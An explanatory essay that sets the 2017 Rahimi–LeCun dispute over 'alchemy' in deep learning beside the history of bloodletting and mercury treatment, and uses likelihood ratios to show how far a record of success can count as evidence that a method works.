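# Practices that seemed to work for centuries and did not, and what they show about trial and error in deep learning

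## What a record of success can and cannot show

Doctors trusted many treatments from experience that turned out to be useless or harmful once somebody compared treated patients with untreated ones. Bloodletting is the best known. Deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, machine translation and image recognition, also rests largely on experience. Engineers try a method and keep it if the results improve, but they have no accepted theory of why it works. Since 2017 researchers have argued over whether this should worry anyone. Their argument raises the general question of how much a record of success proves about the method that gets the credit.

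### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, gave its test-of-time award to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi, who worked at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy.

Rahimi meant "alchemy" less harshly than it sounds. In a blog version of the talk, which Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes, he wrote that alchemy worked and that alchemists invented metallurgy, dyeing techniques, ways of making medicines and modern glass-making. They also thought that they could turn base metals into gold and that "leeches were a fine way to cure diseases". Alchemists trusted the practices that failed as well as those that worked. Rahimi thought such methods would do for a photo-sharing service. But engineers had begun to build systems that govern health care and public debate, and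 for those he wanted "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* reports from the talk.

A few days later, Rahimi and Recht wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that the most important part of rigor was "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories". They complained that empirical work had come to mean beating benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) or "trying things until they work", and they considered "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They wanted researchers to work as experimental physicists do, using controlled experiments to explain a puzzling system piece by piece.

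Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had done much to develop neural networks, the systems on which deep learning relies, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Understanding is good, he wrote, but inventing new methods is also a goal, and historically the invention has almost always come before the theory. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded the aerodynamics of flight. He argued that theorists left to themselves study simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance, so somebody has to build the thing before anybody will explain it. Blaming engineers for the delay was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", who worked on the physics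 of heat after Watt had improved the steam engine.

LeCun also thought the charge was dangerous, because the field had already made the opposite mistake. Nobody could prove that the standard way of training a neural network would find a good solution, although in practice it did. By his account, researchers therefore dropped neural networks for more than ten years and worked on methods that came with proofs. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them somewhere else. LeCun is not a neutral witness to that history, but his example is hard to dismiss, because a field that trusted nothing without a theory would have given up neural networks, which later became its most productive method.

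The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. Within hours Rahimi replied that the rigor he wanted meant "simple experiments, simple theorems", according to Synced. LeCun liked the idea but warned that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist, just as there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity. Both men accepted that theory lagged behind practice, but they differed over how far to rely on the practice in the meantime. Each had a list of precedents, though neither list is necessarily a fair sample. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) added another precedent, comparing cryptography before Claude Shannon's mathematical work to alchemy. The example is useful because people who use a cipher seldom hear about it when somebody breaks it.

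### Trial and error in deep learning

*Benchmarking Culture* (2026) describes machine learning as prediction from examples. Deep learning is machine learning with a neural network of many layers. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) uses an imaginary bank program, SmartCredit, to explain how such a network works. SmartCredit gives loan applicants a credit score, and its network has ten layers of 128 units each. Each unit takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result to the next layer. Each of the roughly 150,000 connections between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight.

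The programmers have millions of old cases in which a human assessor scored the applicant. They feed each case into the network and record the difference between its output and the assessor's score as an error. The training program then works out which small changes to the weights would have reduced the error, and makes them. After many rounds, the outputs come close to the assessor's scores. Nobody has written down a rule for creditworthiness, and the bank cannot tell a rejected applicant what a number in the middle of the network means.

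Training sets the weights, and people choose nearly everything else. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) sorts these choices into the architecture (how the units connect and what functions they apply), the data, the task, and the learning rule, which includes settings such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). According to the paper, the field still makes these choices using methods it discovered "largely through trial and error". In practice, researchers train a network with a new method and keep the method if the network scores better than one trained with the old method.

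A component called SwiGLU is an example. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, contains layers that multiply their input x by a table of weights W₁, apply a simple function, and multiply by a second table W₂. With the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the layer computes max(xW₁, 0)W₂. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacements that compute two weighted versions of the input, pass one through a further function, and multiply the two together number by number. Some of these variants, including SwiGLU, did better than ReLU and GELU, the other usual choice. The builders of the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen language models then adopted SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. Shazeer's explanation for the improvement was "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026),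 which reports the remark, describes the theoretical reasons as still poorly understood six years later and looks for them in how the component affects training.

Rahimi complained that the people who build AI systems do not know why their own techniques work. *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?* (Hutson, 2018) distinguishes this problem from two others that are easy to confuse with it. One is that researchers sometimes cannot repeat each other's results. The other is the "black box" problem, that researchers often cannot tell how a particular trained system reached a particular answer, such as rejecting a loan application.

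Researchers can inspect every weight and every error value, as Simon and colleagues stress, and they know the exact equation for each update. But the interactions are too complex for anyone to derive from the equations which of two methods will do better. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) gives two cases in which older theory was wrong. Classical statistics suggested that very large networks would do worse on new data than smaller ones, and experience with simpler problems suggested that training would get stuck at poor solutions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still lists both puzzles among the questions that a theory of deep learning has to be organized around.

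Some partial theories are useful. Scaling laws predict how a network's error will fall as its builders add data and computing power. Other work lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small network and transfer it to a large one, though Simon and colleagues note that the mathematics does not fully explain how well this works. They also call it "fundamentally unclear" why some learning rules beat others. So for most choices, an engineer has to try both methods and compare the results.

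Medicine, too, uses treatments that nobody fully understands, and Nguyen asks why people call deep learning alchemy but don't say the same of medicine. He answers that deep learning researchers often cannot even say whether to look for an explanation in single units, layers, the training process or the data. His comparison with aircraft engineering matters more to the question of trust. Engineers test aircraft designs that theory already constrains, but in AI, testing has to stand in for theory, so if the tests mislead, there is little else to catch the mistake.

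### How much one success is worth

A *success signal* is any observation that people take as evidence that a method works, such as a recovery, a satisfied user or a higher test score. It always involves a comparison, even if nobody states it. In deep learning, engineers compare a new method with an older or simpler one, called the *baseline*. Shazeer's baselines were ReLU and GELU.

A *controlled comparison* is a test in which two groups or systems differ, as far as possible, only in the method being tested. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* attempts this by comparing SwiGLU with a modified version that has the same number of weights. Larger networks tend to score better anyway, so if the sizes differed, nobody could tell what had caused a difference in scores. Equal size may not be enough. Rahimi and Recht pointed out in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that engineers adjust their architectures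 until the usual learning rule can train them. If they then switch to a faster learning rule, the network may do worse on new data because it was designed around the old rule, which makes the old rule look better than it is.

How far should a success signal change anyone's mind? Probability theory gives a definite answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds one assigns to the method working before the observation, and the posterior odds are the odds one assigns afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the success signal if the method works, divided by its probability if the method does nothing.

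Suppose that 80% of patients with some illness recover without treatment, and that a new drug, if it works, raises this to 90%. A patient takes the drug and recovers. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Someone who beforehand put the odds that the drug works at 1 to 9 should now put them at 1 to 8, which moves the probability from 10% to about 11%. The recovery is very weak evidence that the drug works, though it may feel like proof to the patient and the doctor.

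A failure is stronger evidence than a recovery. If the drug works, 10% of patients fail to recover, against 20% if it does nothing, so one failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and cancels out about six recoveries. The ratios for separate patients multiply. If a doctor treats a hundred people and ninety recover, the combined ratio is about 39, which raises the odds that the drug works from 1:9 to more than 4:1. If eighty recover, the combined ratio is about 1/85, so the record is strong evidence against the drug even though most patients recovered.

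A doctor who treats every patient cannot observe that 80% would have recovered untreated. Suppose the doctor believes the figure is only 20%. Each recovery then appears to multiply the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and ten in a row appear to multiply them by more than three million, when the true figure is a little over three. The doctor may have counted honestly and reasoned correctly, but the 20% did not come from observation. A controlled comparison estimates the untreated recovery rate by leaving some patients untreated.

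Recoveries are even weaker evidence when failures go unreported. If only recoveries reach the reader, every report will describe a recovery whether or not the drug works. The likelihood ratio is then 1/1 = 1, and a thousand such reports leave the odds unchanged. A reader who did not know that failures were left out, and multiplied the odds by 1.125 for each report, would multiply them in total by a number with more than fifty digits. The reports become informative again only if the reader can find out how many patients took the drug.

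LeCun's examples look different from Rahimi's leeches under this rule. A telescope that did not work would not show a distant ship, and an airplane that did not work would stay on the ground. Success almost never occurs without a working device, so the denominator is close to zero, and a single witnessed flight is enough to show that an airplane works, even without a theory of aerodynamics. Many patients treated with leeches would have recovered anyway, so their recovery was much weaker evidence that the treatment worked.

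Deep learning contains claims of both sorts. A program that translates page after page of French into readable English is not doing so by luck, so we can be sure without a theory that the system as a whole works. The claim that SwiGLU in particular helped is much more like the claim about the drug. The same system would probably have translated nearly as well without it, and a slightly higher score could also come from a larger network, a more thorough search for good settings, or chance. Its use in three well-known model families may add little evidence, since teams that adopted it because of the same published tests did not thereby test it again. Even a fair comparison gives a score on only one benchmark, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that such a score supports wider claims only under further assumptions about what the benchmark measures.

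Rahimi wanted better experiments before trusting such methods, and LeCun feared that the field would again abandon methods that worked. Both concerns are reasonable, and both raise the question of when a long record of success deserves trust without a theory.

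## Bloodletting and the first counts of its results

Few treatments have been used for as long as bloodletting. The ancient Egyptians practised it, and Leitch (1970), in *Bleeding*, credits Hippocrates with first defining its uses, which included ridding the body of surplus matter. European doctors were still drawing blood from feverish patients late in the 19th century, and by then some had begun to count how many of those patients died.

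### What doctors did and what they saw

Doctors bled patients by opening a vein in the arm with a lancet, drawing blood through small cuts into a heated cup, or applying leeches. For most of the practice's history they justified it with humoral theory, which traced illness to an imbalance among four bodily fluids and could explain away almost any failure. The practice outlived the theory. One British medical text recommended bleeding for asthma, cancer, cholera, diabetes and about a hundred other conditions, and doctors also used it to treat nosebleeds. An adult has about five litres of blood, and for fevers and inflammations doctors often took one to three litres within hours of first seeing the patient, according to *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021).

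In July 1824 a French sergeant fainted from loss of blood after somebody stabbed him through the chest. Doctors at the hospital bled him at once to prevent inflammation, again that night and the next morning, and then five more times in fourteen hours. When the wound became inflamed about two weeks later, they applied 32 leeches, then another 40 over the next few days. He left the hospital in October. His physician estimated that he had lost 170 ounces (4.8 litres) of blood, not counting what the leeches took, and wrote that "the life of the patient was preserved" by this loss.

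Doctors of the time found such cases convincing. Carter's *The Decline of Therapeutic Bloodletting and the Collapse of Traditional Medicine* opens its first chapter with James Wardrop's 1833 remark that "there is no doubt of its multiplied results in the treatment of disease". Bleeding has visible effects that looked like the illness easing. A feverish patient who loses a litre of blood turns pale, feels cooler to the touch and lies quietly, and the pulse softens. Doctors decided how much blood to take by watching the pulse, the flush of the face, the look of the blood and the first signs of fainting.

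Doctors also remembered the patients who lived. In *Pneumonia* (1888), the Philadelphia physician Henry Hartshorne recalled bleeding a twelve-year-old boy who was close to collapse from cholera in 1849. The boy revived while his arm was still bleeding, and recovered. Hartshorne considered the value of bleeding "amply proved to me, on my own person, and on many patients". His teacher at the Pennsylvania Hospital, George Wood, also bled pneumonia patients, but had admitted in an 1847 textbook that otherwise healthy people with ordinary pneumonia often recovered "even without remedies".

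Hartshorne had learned the practice from his father, a pupil of Benjamin Rush, the best-known physician in the United States. Rush thought the state of the arteries was the key to disease, and took more blood than most doctors of his day. In 1793 yellow fever killed about a tenth of the people of Philadelphia. Rush bled his patients heavily and repeatedly and purged them with a mercury compound. When he fell ill, he took the same treatment and recovered. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment versus authority*, pairs him with James Lind, the naval surgeon who had tested remedies for scurvy side by side. Rush had no comparable group of unbled patients.

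François Broussais was the leading advocate of bloodletting in Paris. He taught that all fevers came from an inflamed organ, and he treated them by putting leeches on the skin nearest to it. A patient with pneumonia might have a chest covered in leeches. In 1833 alone, France imported 42 million leeches for medical use (Morabia, 2006, *Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis and the evaluation of bloodletting*).

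### Hamilton's soldiers

Doubts about bleeding were much older than Broussais. The James Lind Library, an online archive on the history of testing treatments, lists thirteen works on the question from before 1835, the earliest from the 10th century. In a book published in 1648, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont challenged other doctors to divide fever patients into two groups by casting lots. They would bleed and purge one group, he would treat the other without bleeding or purging, and both sides would count the deaths. *The ‘bloody Moloch’* notes that historians have regarded this as the first proposal for a randomized trial. There is no record of anyone taking up the challenge.

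*Dissertatio Medica Inauguralis De Synocho Castrensi* (1816), an Edinburgh medical thesis on camp fever by Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, gives early figures on bloodletting. Hamilton had been an army surgeon in the Peninsular War against Napoleon. He wrote that he and two colleagues had admitted 366 sick soldiers in rotation, so that each surgeon received a third of them, and had given them as nearly as possible the same care and comforts. Hamilton and a Mr Anderson never bled their patients, but the third surgeon did. Anderson lost two men, Hamilton four and the third surgeon thirty-five.

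A third of 366 is 122, so about 29% of the bled soldiers died, compared with 2.5% of the others. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and rotation would have kept the surgeons from choosing their patients. If the trial took place as Hamilton described it, it is far better evidence than anything the next generation produced.

The trial may not have taken place. Hamilton's biographer, Lisa Rosner, calls it "almost certainly a fabrication". His papers survive because his wife's divorce solicitor left a trunk of them at the Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh in the 1830s. His very detailed diaries do not mention the trial. Milne and Chalmers (2014), in *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting*, defend him. Hamilton was unfaithful to his wife and bad at paying his debts, but he kept careful records of every patient's age, disease, diet and treatment,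 and the army publicly commended his hospital work. They add that even if Hamilton invented the trial, he must have thought that rotation and equal care would impress his examiners.

His record-keeping makes it harder to explain why the diaries don't mention the comparison, though, and the result is suspiciously large. No later comparison of any size found that bleeding multiplied deaths more than tenfold, except one in Edinburgh that has serious problems of its own. In any case, the report changed nothing, because it was at the end of a Latin thesis and historians noticed it only in recent decades.

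### Louis and the numerical method

Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis worked at the Paris hospital La Charité and doubted Broussais's theory. He picked 77 patients from years of case notes, all of whom had been in good health when the same well-defined pneumonia began. Morabia and a colleague later showed Louis's description of a case to 43 present-day chest physicians, and all of them accepted it as pneumonia. Louis published first results in 1828 and a full account in *Recherches sur les effets de la saignée dans quelques maladies inflammatoires* (1835).

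Louis divided the patients into 41 whose doctors first bled them between the first and fourth days of the illness and 36 first bled between the fifth and ninth days. He reported that three sevenths of the early group and one fourth of the late group died. That corresponds to 18 deaths (44%) and 9 deaths (25%), and the total matches the 27 deaths that Brabin counts from the same hospital. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd". Yet the illness was three days shorter on average in the early group.

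Louis's figures cannot show how his patients would have fared without bleeding, because all 77 were bled. They therefore do not prove that bloodletting was useless, though popular accounts often credit him with proving it. They do count against the narrower claim that prompt bleeding saves lives. Louis himself concluded only that the treatment's usefulness had "narrow limits". He still advised bleeding in severe inflammations, and he preferred the lancet to leeches without giving numbers to compare them.

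The two groups also differed in ways that affect survival. Their average ages were close, 41 and 38, but Louis noticed that patients over fifty were nearly twice as numerous among those bled on the first day as among those bled later. He thought this must have greatly influenced mortality, and he was probably right, since by Brabin's figures the patients who died at La Charité averaged 49 years of age and the survivors 35. Louis also suspected that the late group had already passed the worst of the illness, but he found no difference when he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups.

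That check could not remove the problem entirely. Patients who died or recovered within the first four days could not enter the late group, so it contained only people who were still alive and ill after that time. Leaving quick recoveries out of the late group would make early bleeding appear to shorten the illness even if it did nothing.

The numbers were also small. Morabia calculates a P-value of 0.07, which means that if the timing of bleeding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. He concludes that early bleeding is highly unlikely to have protected patients, which seems fair if chance is the only source of error considered. The figures are much weaker evidence that early bleeding killed people.

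### The argument over counting

Louis's opponents seldom made these criticisms, and many objected to counting patients at all. In 1835 a committee of the Paris Academy of Sciences rejected the use of statistics in a dispute over operations for bladder stones. Its spokesman, François Double, complained that a statistician must first forget that a man is an individual and treat him as a fraction of the species. Double also thought no doctor could ever collect enough cases.

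Two years later the Academy of Medicine took up the question, and Benigno Risueño d'Amador, a physician from Montpellier, spoke against Louis's "numerical method" over seven sessions. *Probabilistic thinking and the evaluation of therapies, 1700-1900* (Tröhler, 2020) summarizes his case. D'Amador said that counting would turn medicine into a lottery when patients needed certainty. He asked what would happen to the minority if doctors gave everyone the treatment that suited the majority. He also accused Louis of grouping unlike patients together, and wanted doctors to reason from similar cases instead.

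Louis had already answered the last objection in his book. He wrote that doctors need to count because nobody can judge every case exactly. Anyone who reasons from similar cases also has to decide which cases are similar, so the objection applies to every method. He imagined an epidemic in which doctors gave one treatment to five hundred patients "taken indiscriminately" and another to five hundred more. The unavoidable errors would be the same in both groups, so they would "mutually compensate each other".

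The first half of this reply is good, but the second half is true only if nothing about the patients influences which treatment they get. Random allocation achieves this, as Morabia points out, but Louis had not used it, and his figures on the over-fifties show an error that did not cancel. Larger numbers would not have helped, because if older patients tend to get bled sooner, this will happen among a thousand patients just as it did among 77. Even random allocation would not correct mistakes in recording who received which treatment or what became of them.

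In an 1840 textbook, Jules Gavarret, a physician with mathematical training, argued that doctors should ignore a difference between two treatments unless it exceeded a limit that depended on the number of patients. He asked for odds of 212 to 1 that the difference was not due to chance, which he estimated would take at least 200 patients in each group, and preferably 300. For groups as small as Louis's, death rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points to meet this standard, and Louis had found a difference of 19 points. German doctors took an interest in the book, but French doctors largely ignored it. In the 1860s Armand Trousseau, a leading Paris clinician, was still protesting that the numerical method turned the physician into a clerk.

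### Dietl's three treatments

Joseph Dietl, a physician at the Wieden hospital in Vienna, compared bled patients with unbled ones, which Louis had not done. He published the results in 1849 in his book on bleeding in pneumonia, *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung*. Hartshorne gives the sizes of his groups, and Brabin gives the deaths. Dietl had 380 patients in three groups. He bled 85, of whom 17 died, or 20% (Brabin's table prints 22%). Another 106 received tartar emetic, a poisonous antimony compound that causes vomiting. The remaining 189 had only a regulated diet, and one in 13.5 died, or 14 people (7%).

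Neither account gives the number of deaths in the tartar emetic group, but Brabin counts 36 deaths among all the unbled patients. Subtracting the 14 deaths among patients who received neither treatment leaves 22 deaths among the 106 patients given tartar emetic, or 21%. They died as often as the patients whom Dietl bled. Anyone who compared only these two standard treatments would have concluded that they were equally good, although both groups died at almost three times the rate of patients who received neither.

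The gap between bleeding and diet was 12.6 percentage points, just short of the 13.4 or so that Gavarret's strict standard would have required. A modern statistician would be less demanding and would rule out chance. The larger problem is that neither Hartshorne nor Brabin reports how Dietl decided which patients got which treatment. If he reserved bleeding for the patients who looked worst, more of them would have died whatever he did. Hartshorne complained that Dietl gave too few details about the fatal cases for anyone to check. Dietl later treated 750 more patients without bleeding, and one in 10.8 of them died, about 9%. That was somewhat worse than his diet group but less than half the rate among the patients he had bled.

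### The Edinburgh dispute

Doctors in Edinburgh had almost stopped bleeding pneumonia patients before they agreed on a reason. *Change of type as an explanation for the decline of therapeutic bloodletting* (2010) describes how William Alison, a senior physician in the city, suggested in lectures between 1850 and 1852 that the disease had changed. Bleeding might help in one form of pneumonia and harm in another, so if the common form had changed since his youth, doctors had been right to bleed patients then and were right to stop.

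John Hughes Bennett, a younger pathologist, denied that any such change had occurred. *Therapeutic explanation and the Edinburgh bloodletting controversy* (Warner, 1980) begins with his remark to students in 1849 that pathology had "marched forward" while treatment lagged behind. Bennett studied inflammation under the microscope and had come to regard it as a disorder of nutrition, so he saw no sense in weakening patients and gave them nourishing food, including beef tea. Alison replied that if Bennett's pathology implied that most doctors had been wrong, this was a reason to doubt the pathology.

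Alison's idea was not foolish, since diseases do change. But it allowed him to keep the whole record of past successes while accepting that the treatment no longer worked, and by the 1850s nobody could go back and examine the pneumonia of 1820. Bennett answered with hospital records. Brabin has collected his figures along with others from the period, and four hospitals reported deaths both with and without bleeding:

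| Hospital | Deaths among bled patients | Deaths among unbled patients |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh Royal Infirmary | 222 of 648 (34.3%), 1839–49 | 3 of 115 (2.6%), 1849–63 |
| Seraphim Hospital, Stockholm | 120 of 1,040 (11.5%), 1840–47 | 161 of 1,576 (10.2%), 1848–55 |
| King's College Hospital, London | 4 of 25 (16.0%), 1840–47 | 6 of 53 (11.3%), 1847–59 |
| Wieden Hospital, Vienna | 17 of 85 (20.0%) | 36 of 295 (12.2%) |

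The unbled patients did better everywhere, but the size of the difference varied widely. In Edinburgh the death rate fell by more than nine tenths. In Stockholm, where the numbers were largest, it barely changed. If bleeding alone had caused the Edinburgh deaths, the Stockholm doctors should have seen a large improvement when they gave it up. Bennett's unbled patients were comparatively young, with an average age of 31 according to Hartshorne. Hartshorne also quotes a death rate of one in 8.2, or 12%, for the same infirmary in 1842, which is hard to reconcile with Bennett's 34% for the decade.

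Brabin combines all the series in which the treatment was clearly stated. Of 2,648 bled patients, 19.9% died, against 12.8% of 3,486 unbled patients. The death rate among bled patients depends heavily on the Edinburgh figures, and it falls to about 15% without Bennett's 648 cases. Most of the unbled patients were also treated later, when hospitals had already cut back on bleeding, so other changes in the meantime could have contributed to the difference.

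Defenders of bloodletting had totals of their own. Hartshorne used a table of 11,175 cases from a British review of 1858 and found one death per 11.1 bled patients and one per 9.7 others. His figure for the unbled left out 280 patients who received chloroform, of whom only one in 23.9 died, but it also left out patients on opium, who did very badly. He then argued that pneumonia had become deadlier since doctors gave up bloodletting. At the Pennsylvania Hospital he counted 1 death in 16 cases in 1845–47 and 29 in 93 in 1884–86. The physician William Osler showed him another count from the same hospital, with 4 deaths in 25 cases for the earlier years and 30 in 88 for the later ones.

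Hartshorne's before-and-after comparison has the same form as Bennett's but supports the opposite conclusion. A reader who accepts one has no good reason to dismiss the other without knowing what else changed at each hospital. Counting was still better than relying on memory, because both men now had to explain figures that anyone could check. But the figures could not settle the dispute as long as the groups differed in age, date of treatment and severity of illness.

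### Why the practice declined slowly

The counts helped end bloodletting, but they were not the only cause. The philosopher Joseph Agassi, whom Carter quotes, held that doctors abandoned the practice only after "the claim that it is beneficial was tested and refuted", but this does not fit the order of events well. Morabia notes that Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis's book appeared, and he finds the book's influence hard to assess. In Edinburgh too, practice changed before the argument began. Historians also point to new ideas about inflammation and a fashion for supporting patients with food and alcohol. As for the counts, Brabin credits Louis's report with prompting hospitals in seven countries to publish their pneumonia deaths within twenty years, and in 1865 the physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that comparison had shown bleeding for pneumonia to be "a mere therapeutic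 illusion".

Other doctors trusted their own observations over somebody else's numbers. Bennett complained in *On the Restorative Treatment of Pneumonia* (1869) that practitioners formed a favourable opinion of a treatment "after watching a few cases" and then published it. Louis's findings also threatened the standing of physicians whose authority rested on bedside experience, and the profession had no accepted procedure for withdrawing a treatment. Osler's textbook of 1892 recommended taking about half a litre of blood in some cases of pneumonia. Later editors kept the advice until 1947, reasoning that bleeding relieves an overloaded heart.

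Bleeding does lower the pressure in the veins, and the British cardiologist Paul Wood still thought it worth keeping for that purpose in the mid-20th century. Doctors today regularly draw blood to treat a few diseases. This removes excess iron in hemochromatosis and excess red blood cells in polycythemia vera. It also improves porphyria cutanea tarda, which blisters the skin, by lowering the patient's iron. Surgeons sometimes use leeches to drain blood from reattached tissue.

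Brabin suggests that iron might also explain some of the old successes in pneumonia. Bacteria need iron to grow, and losing two litres of blood removes nearly 900 milligrams of iron, about a quarter of what a man's body contains. Moderate bleeding at the start of an infection might therefore have starved the bacteria. In three hospital series from Paris and Boston, survivors who were bled within two days of falling ill recovered in 12 days on average, compared with 18 days for those bled later.

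This is weak support, because 13 of the 21 survivors in the early group came from Boston, where the patients were about ten years younger than at La Charité, and because the comparison leaves out everyone who died. It also shares a flaw with Louis's figures, since only patients who were still ill could be bled late. Brabin estimated the iron losses from the volume of blood and does not claim to have shown a benefit. He accepts that taking large amounts of blood probably did harm, and notes that no randomized trial has tested early, moderate bleeding in pneumonia.

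## Mercury for syphilis, fevers and teething

Benjamin Rush purged his yellow fever patients with calomel (mercurous chloride), a white powder that doctors also gave for cholera, dysentery, liver complaints and worms. Mercury is a poison, and its users could see the harm it did. Patients drooled, their breath stank and their teeth came loose. Doctors still treated syphilis with mercury for more than four hundred years, and British parents could buy it as a teething powder as late as the 1950s.

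### Syphilis and its silent period

Guaiac, the wood of an American tree, was an early rival to mercury. Patients sweated under blankets and drank a decoction of the wood every day for 30 days, according to *Brief History of Syphilis*. The German writer Ulrich von Hutten, who had syphilis, recommended guaiac and described what mercury had done to him. The physician Paracelsus preferred mercury, and his view prevailed. According to an 1878 notice of a French thesis, *Physiological and Therapeutic Properties of Mercury*, organized opposition to mercury for syphilis began only at the end of the 18th century.

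Guaiac has no known effect on syphilis, yet patients were satisfied with it too. The normal course of the disease explains how either mercury or guaiac could seem to work.

| Time since infection | Course without treatment | What a doctor giving mercury would see |
|---|---|---|
| About three weeks | A sore appears and heals within three to six weeks | The sore heals soon after treatment starts |
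| Weeks to months later | A rash appears, often with fever, and fades; it may return in the first few years | The rash fades during treatment |
| Years, often the rest of life | No symptoms | Treatment ends and the patient seems cured |
| Ten to thirty years, in a minority | Damage to skin, bones, heart, arteries or brain | The patient may have left the doctor's care long ago |

A 30-day course of guaiac that began when the sore appeared would end at about the time the sore healed. Mercury treatment lasted much longer, usually two years of daily pills according to *Some Points on the Modern Treatment of Syphilis* (1909). Ayres, in *The Treatment of Syphilis* (1902), recommended a continuous full dose for about three years. By then most patients would have reached the silent period whatever they had taken.

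The best evidence on the untreated disease comes from Oslo. Caesar Boeck, a professor of skin diseases there, believed that mercury interfered with the body's defences. Between 1891 and 1910 he withheld it from about 2,000 patients with early syphilis and kept them in hospital until their sores and rashes had gone. His successor, Edvin Bruusgaard, traced 473 of them and published the results in 1929. Trygve Gjestland published a larger follow-up in 1955. About a quarter of the patients relapsed with new sores or rashes, mostly within a few years. About 28% developed late syphilis, and the disease killed roughly 15% of the men and 8% of the women.

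Since the early signs healed without mercury, their healing under mercury was little evidence that it worked (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Late syphilis would have been a better test, but a doctor needed to know how often it occurred in untreated patients. If a doctor had followed every mercury patient for life and found that 72% escaped late syphilis, the record would have looked impressive but been no better than that of Boeck's untreated patients. The Oslo figures don't show how mercury patients in the same city would have fared, because Boeck had no such group for comparison. Gjestland also could not trace every patient, and those he missed may have done better or worse than those he found.

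American doctors had tried giving up mercury earlier in the nineteenth century. *Mercurial Treatment of Syphilis* (1878) describes how herbalists and homeopaths turned the public against the drug, and how many physicians then stopped prescribing it, partly to please their patients. They went back to it because cures without it proved "only temporary". But a symptom-free period followed by a relapse is common in untreated syphilis, and nobody had compared how often this happened with and without mercury. Patients who abandoned the pills because of colic and sore mouths often noticed no symptoms at first, but the 1909 article declared that they "were consequently never cured". Doctors counted a symptom-free period as a cure only if the patient had finished the mercury, and considered it misleading if the patient had stopped early or taken something else.

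The London surgeon Jonathan Hutchinson made a more careful argument, which *Mercury in Syphilis* summarized in 1874. He thought mercury "probably a true vital antidote" and offered two proofs of cure. Patients returned to good health, and some later caught syphilis again, which he took to mean that the first infection had gone. The return to health proves little, for the reasons above. Reinfection is better evidence, but it would support mercury only if untreated patients caught the disease a second time less often. Hutchinson also wanted treatment to begin as soon as a sore showed signs of hardening. Doctors had no blood test for syphilis until 1906, so some of the sores they treated this early were probably something else.

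Mercury's harms were hard to separate from those of the disease. Late syphilis and mercury can both destroy bone and disturb the mind. A doctor who found a decayed jaw or a trembling hand in a syphilis patient who had taken mercury could blame the syphilis, and sometimes would have been right. Some suspected that mercury secretly attacked the bones years after it was taken. The Kentucky physician Lunsford Yandell (1872), in *The Remedial Value of Mercury*, called this suspicion "wholly unfounded", but he gave no comparison with patients who had never taken the drug.

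It is still unclear whether mercury did anything against the infection itself. Hutchinson may have been partly right, since a substance that poisons patients may also poison bacteria, but nobody has shown that mercury prevented late syphilis. Better drugs seem to have done more than trials to end its use, though this is arguable. Doubters had been treating patients without mercury for generations, and Boeck's results supported them, but most doctors kept using it until they had something stronger. Salvarsan, an arsenic compound, arrived in 1910, and many doctors gave mercury alongside it. Penicillin replaced both in the 1940s, just as randomized trials were coming into use, which left little reason to test mercury.

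### Salivation as a sign of healing

Mercury poisoning causes heavy salivation, and for a long time doctors took this as the sign that they had given enough mercury. Yandell remembered his teacher's wards in Baltimore fifty years earlier, where rows of patients lay with swollen faces and bowls under their chins. A doctor then was "never so well pleased" as when the patient's gums became sore, and if calomel did not make them sore, he rubbed mercury ointment into the patient's thighs.

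The belief came from a real observation. Yandell recalled that patients with acute diseases usually began to recover as soon as they salivated, so "the inference was natural" that the salivation had cured them. *On the Treatment of the Venereal Disease by Mercury* quotes a writer who made this a formal argument. He reasoned that mercury produced salivation whenever it helped a patient and failed to cure whenever it didn't, so salivation must be a sign of its healing action. His example was a delicate woman with a liver complaint whose doctor kept raising the dose. She swallowed enough mercury to salivate half a dozen vigorous young men and only grew weaker, but the writer did not conclude that the mercury was weakening her.

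A simpler explanation, at least for acute diseases, is that salivation usually takes some days to appear, so a patient who dies on the second day of cholera dies before it can start. Those who salivate are therefore mostly people who have already survived the worst. The same problem affected Louis's late group, which could include only patients still alive on the fifth day. Very sick patients may also have absorbed less of the drug. During the Lexington cholera epidemic of 1833, a Dr Cooke gave one young man a tablespoonful of calomel every six hours for three days, and another man ten tablespoonfuls in two days. The first died, and the calomel passed through his bowels unchanged. The second recovered and was "somewhat salivated".

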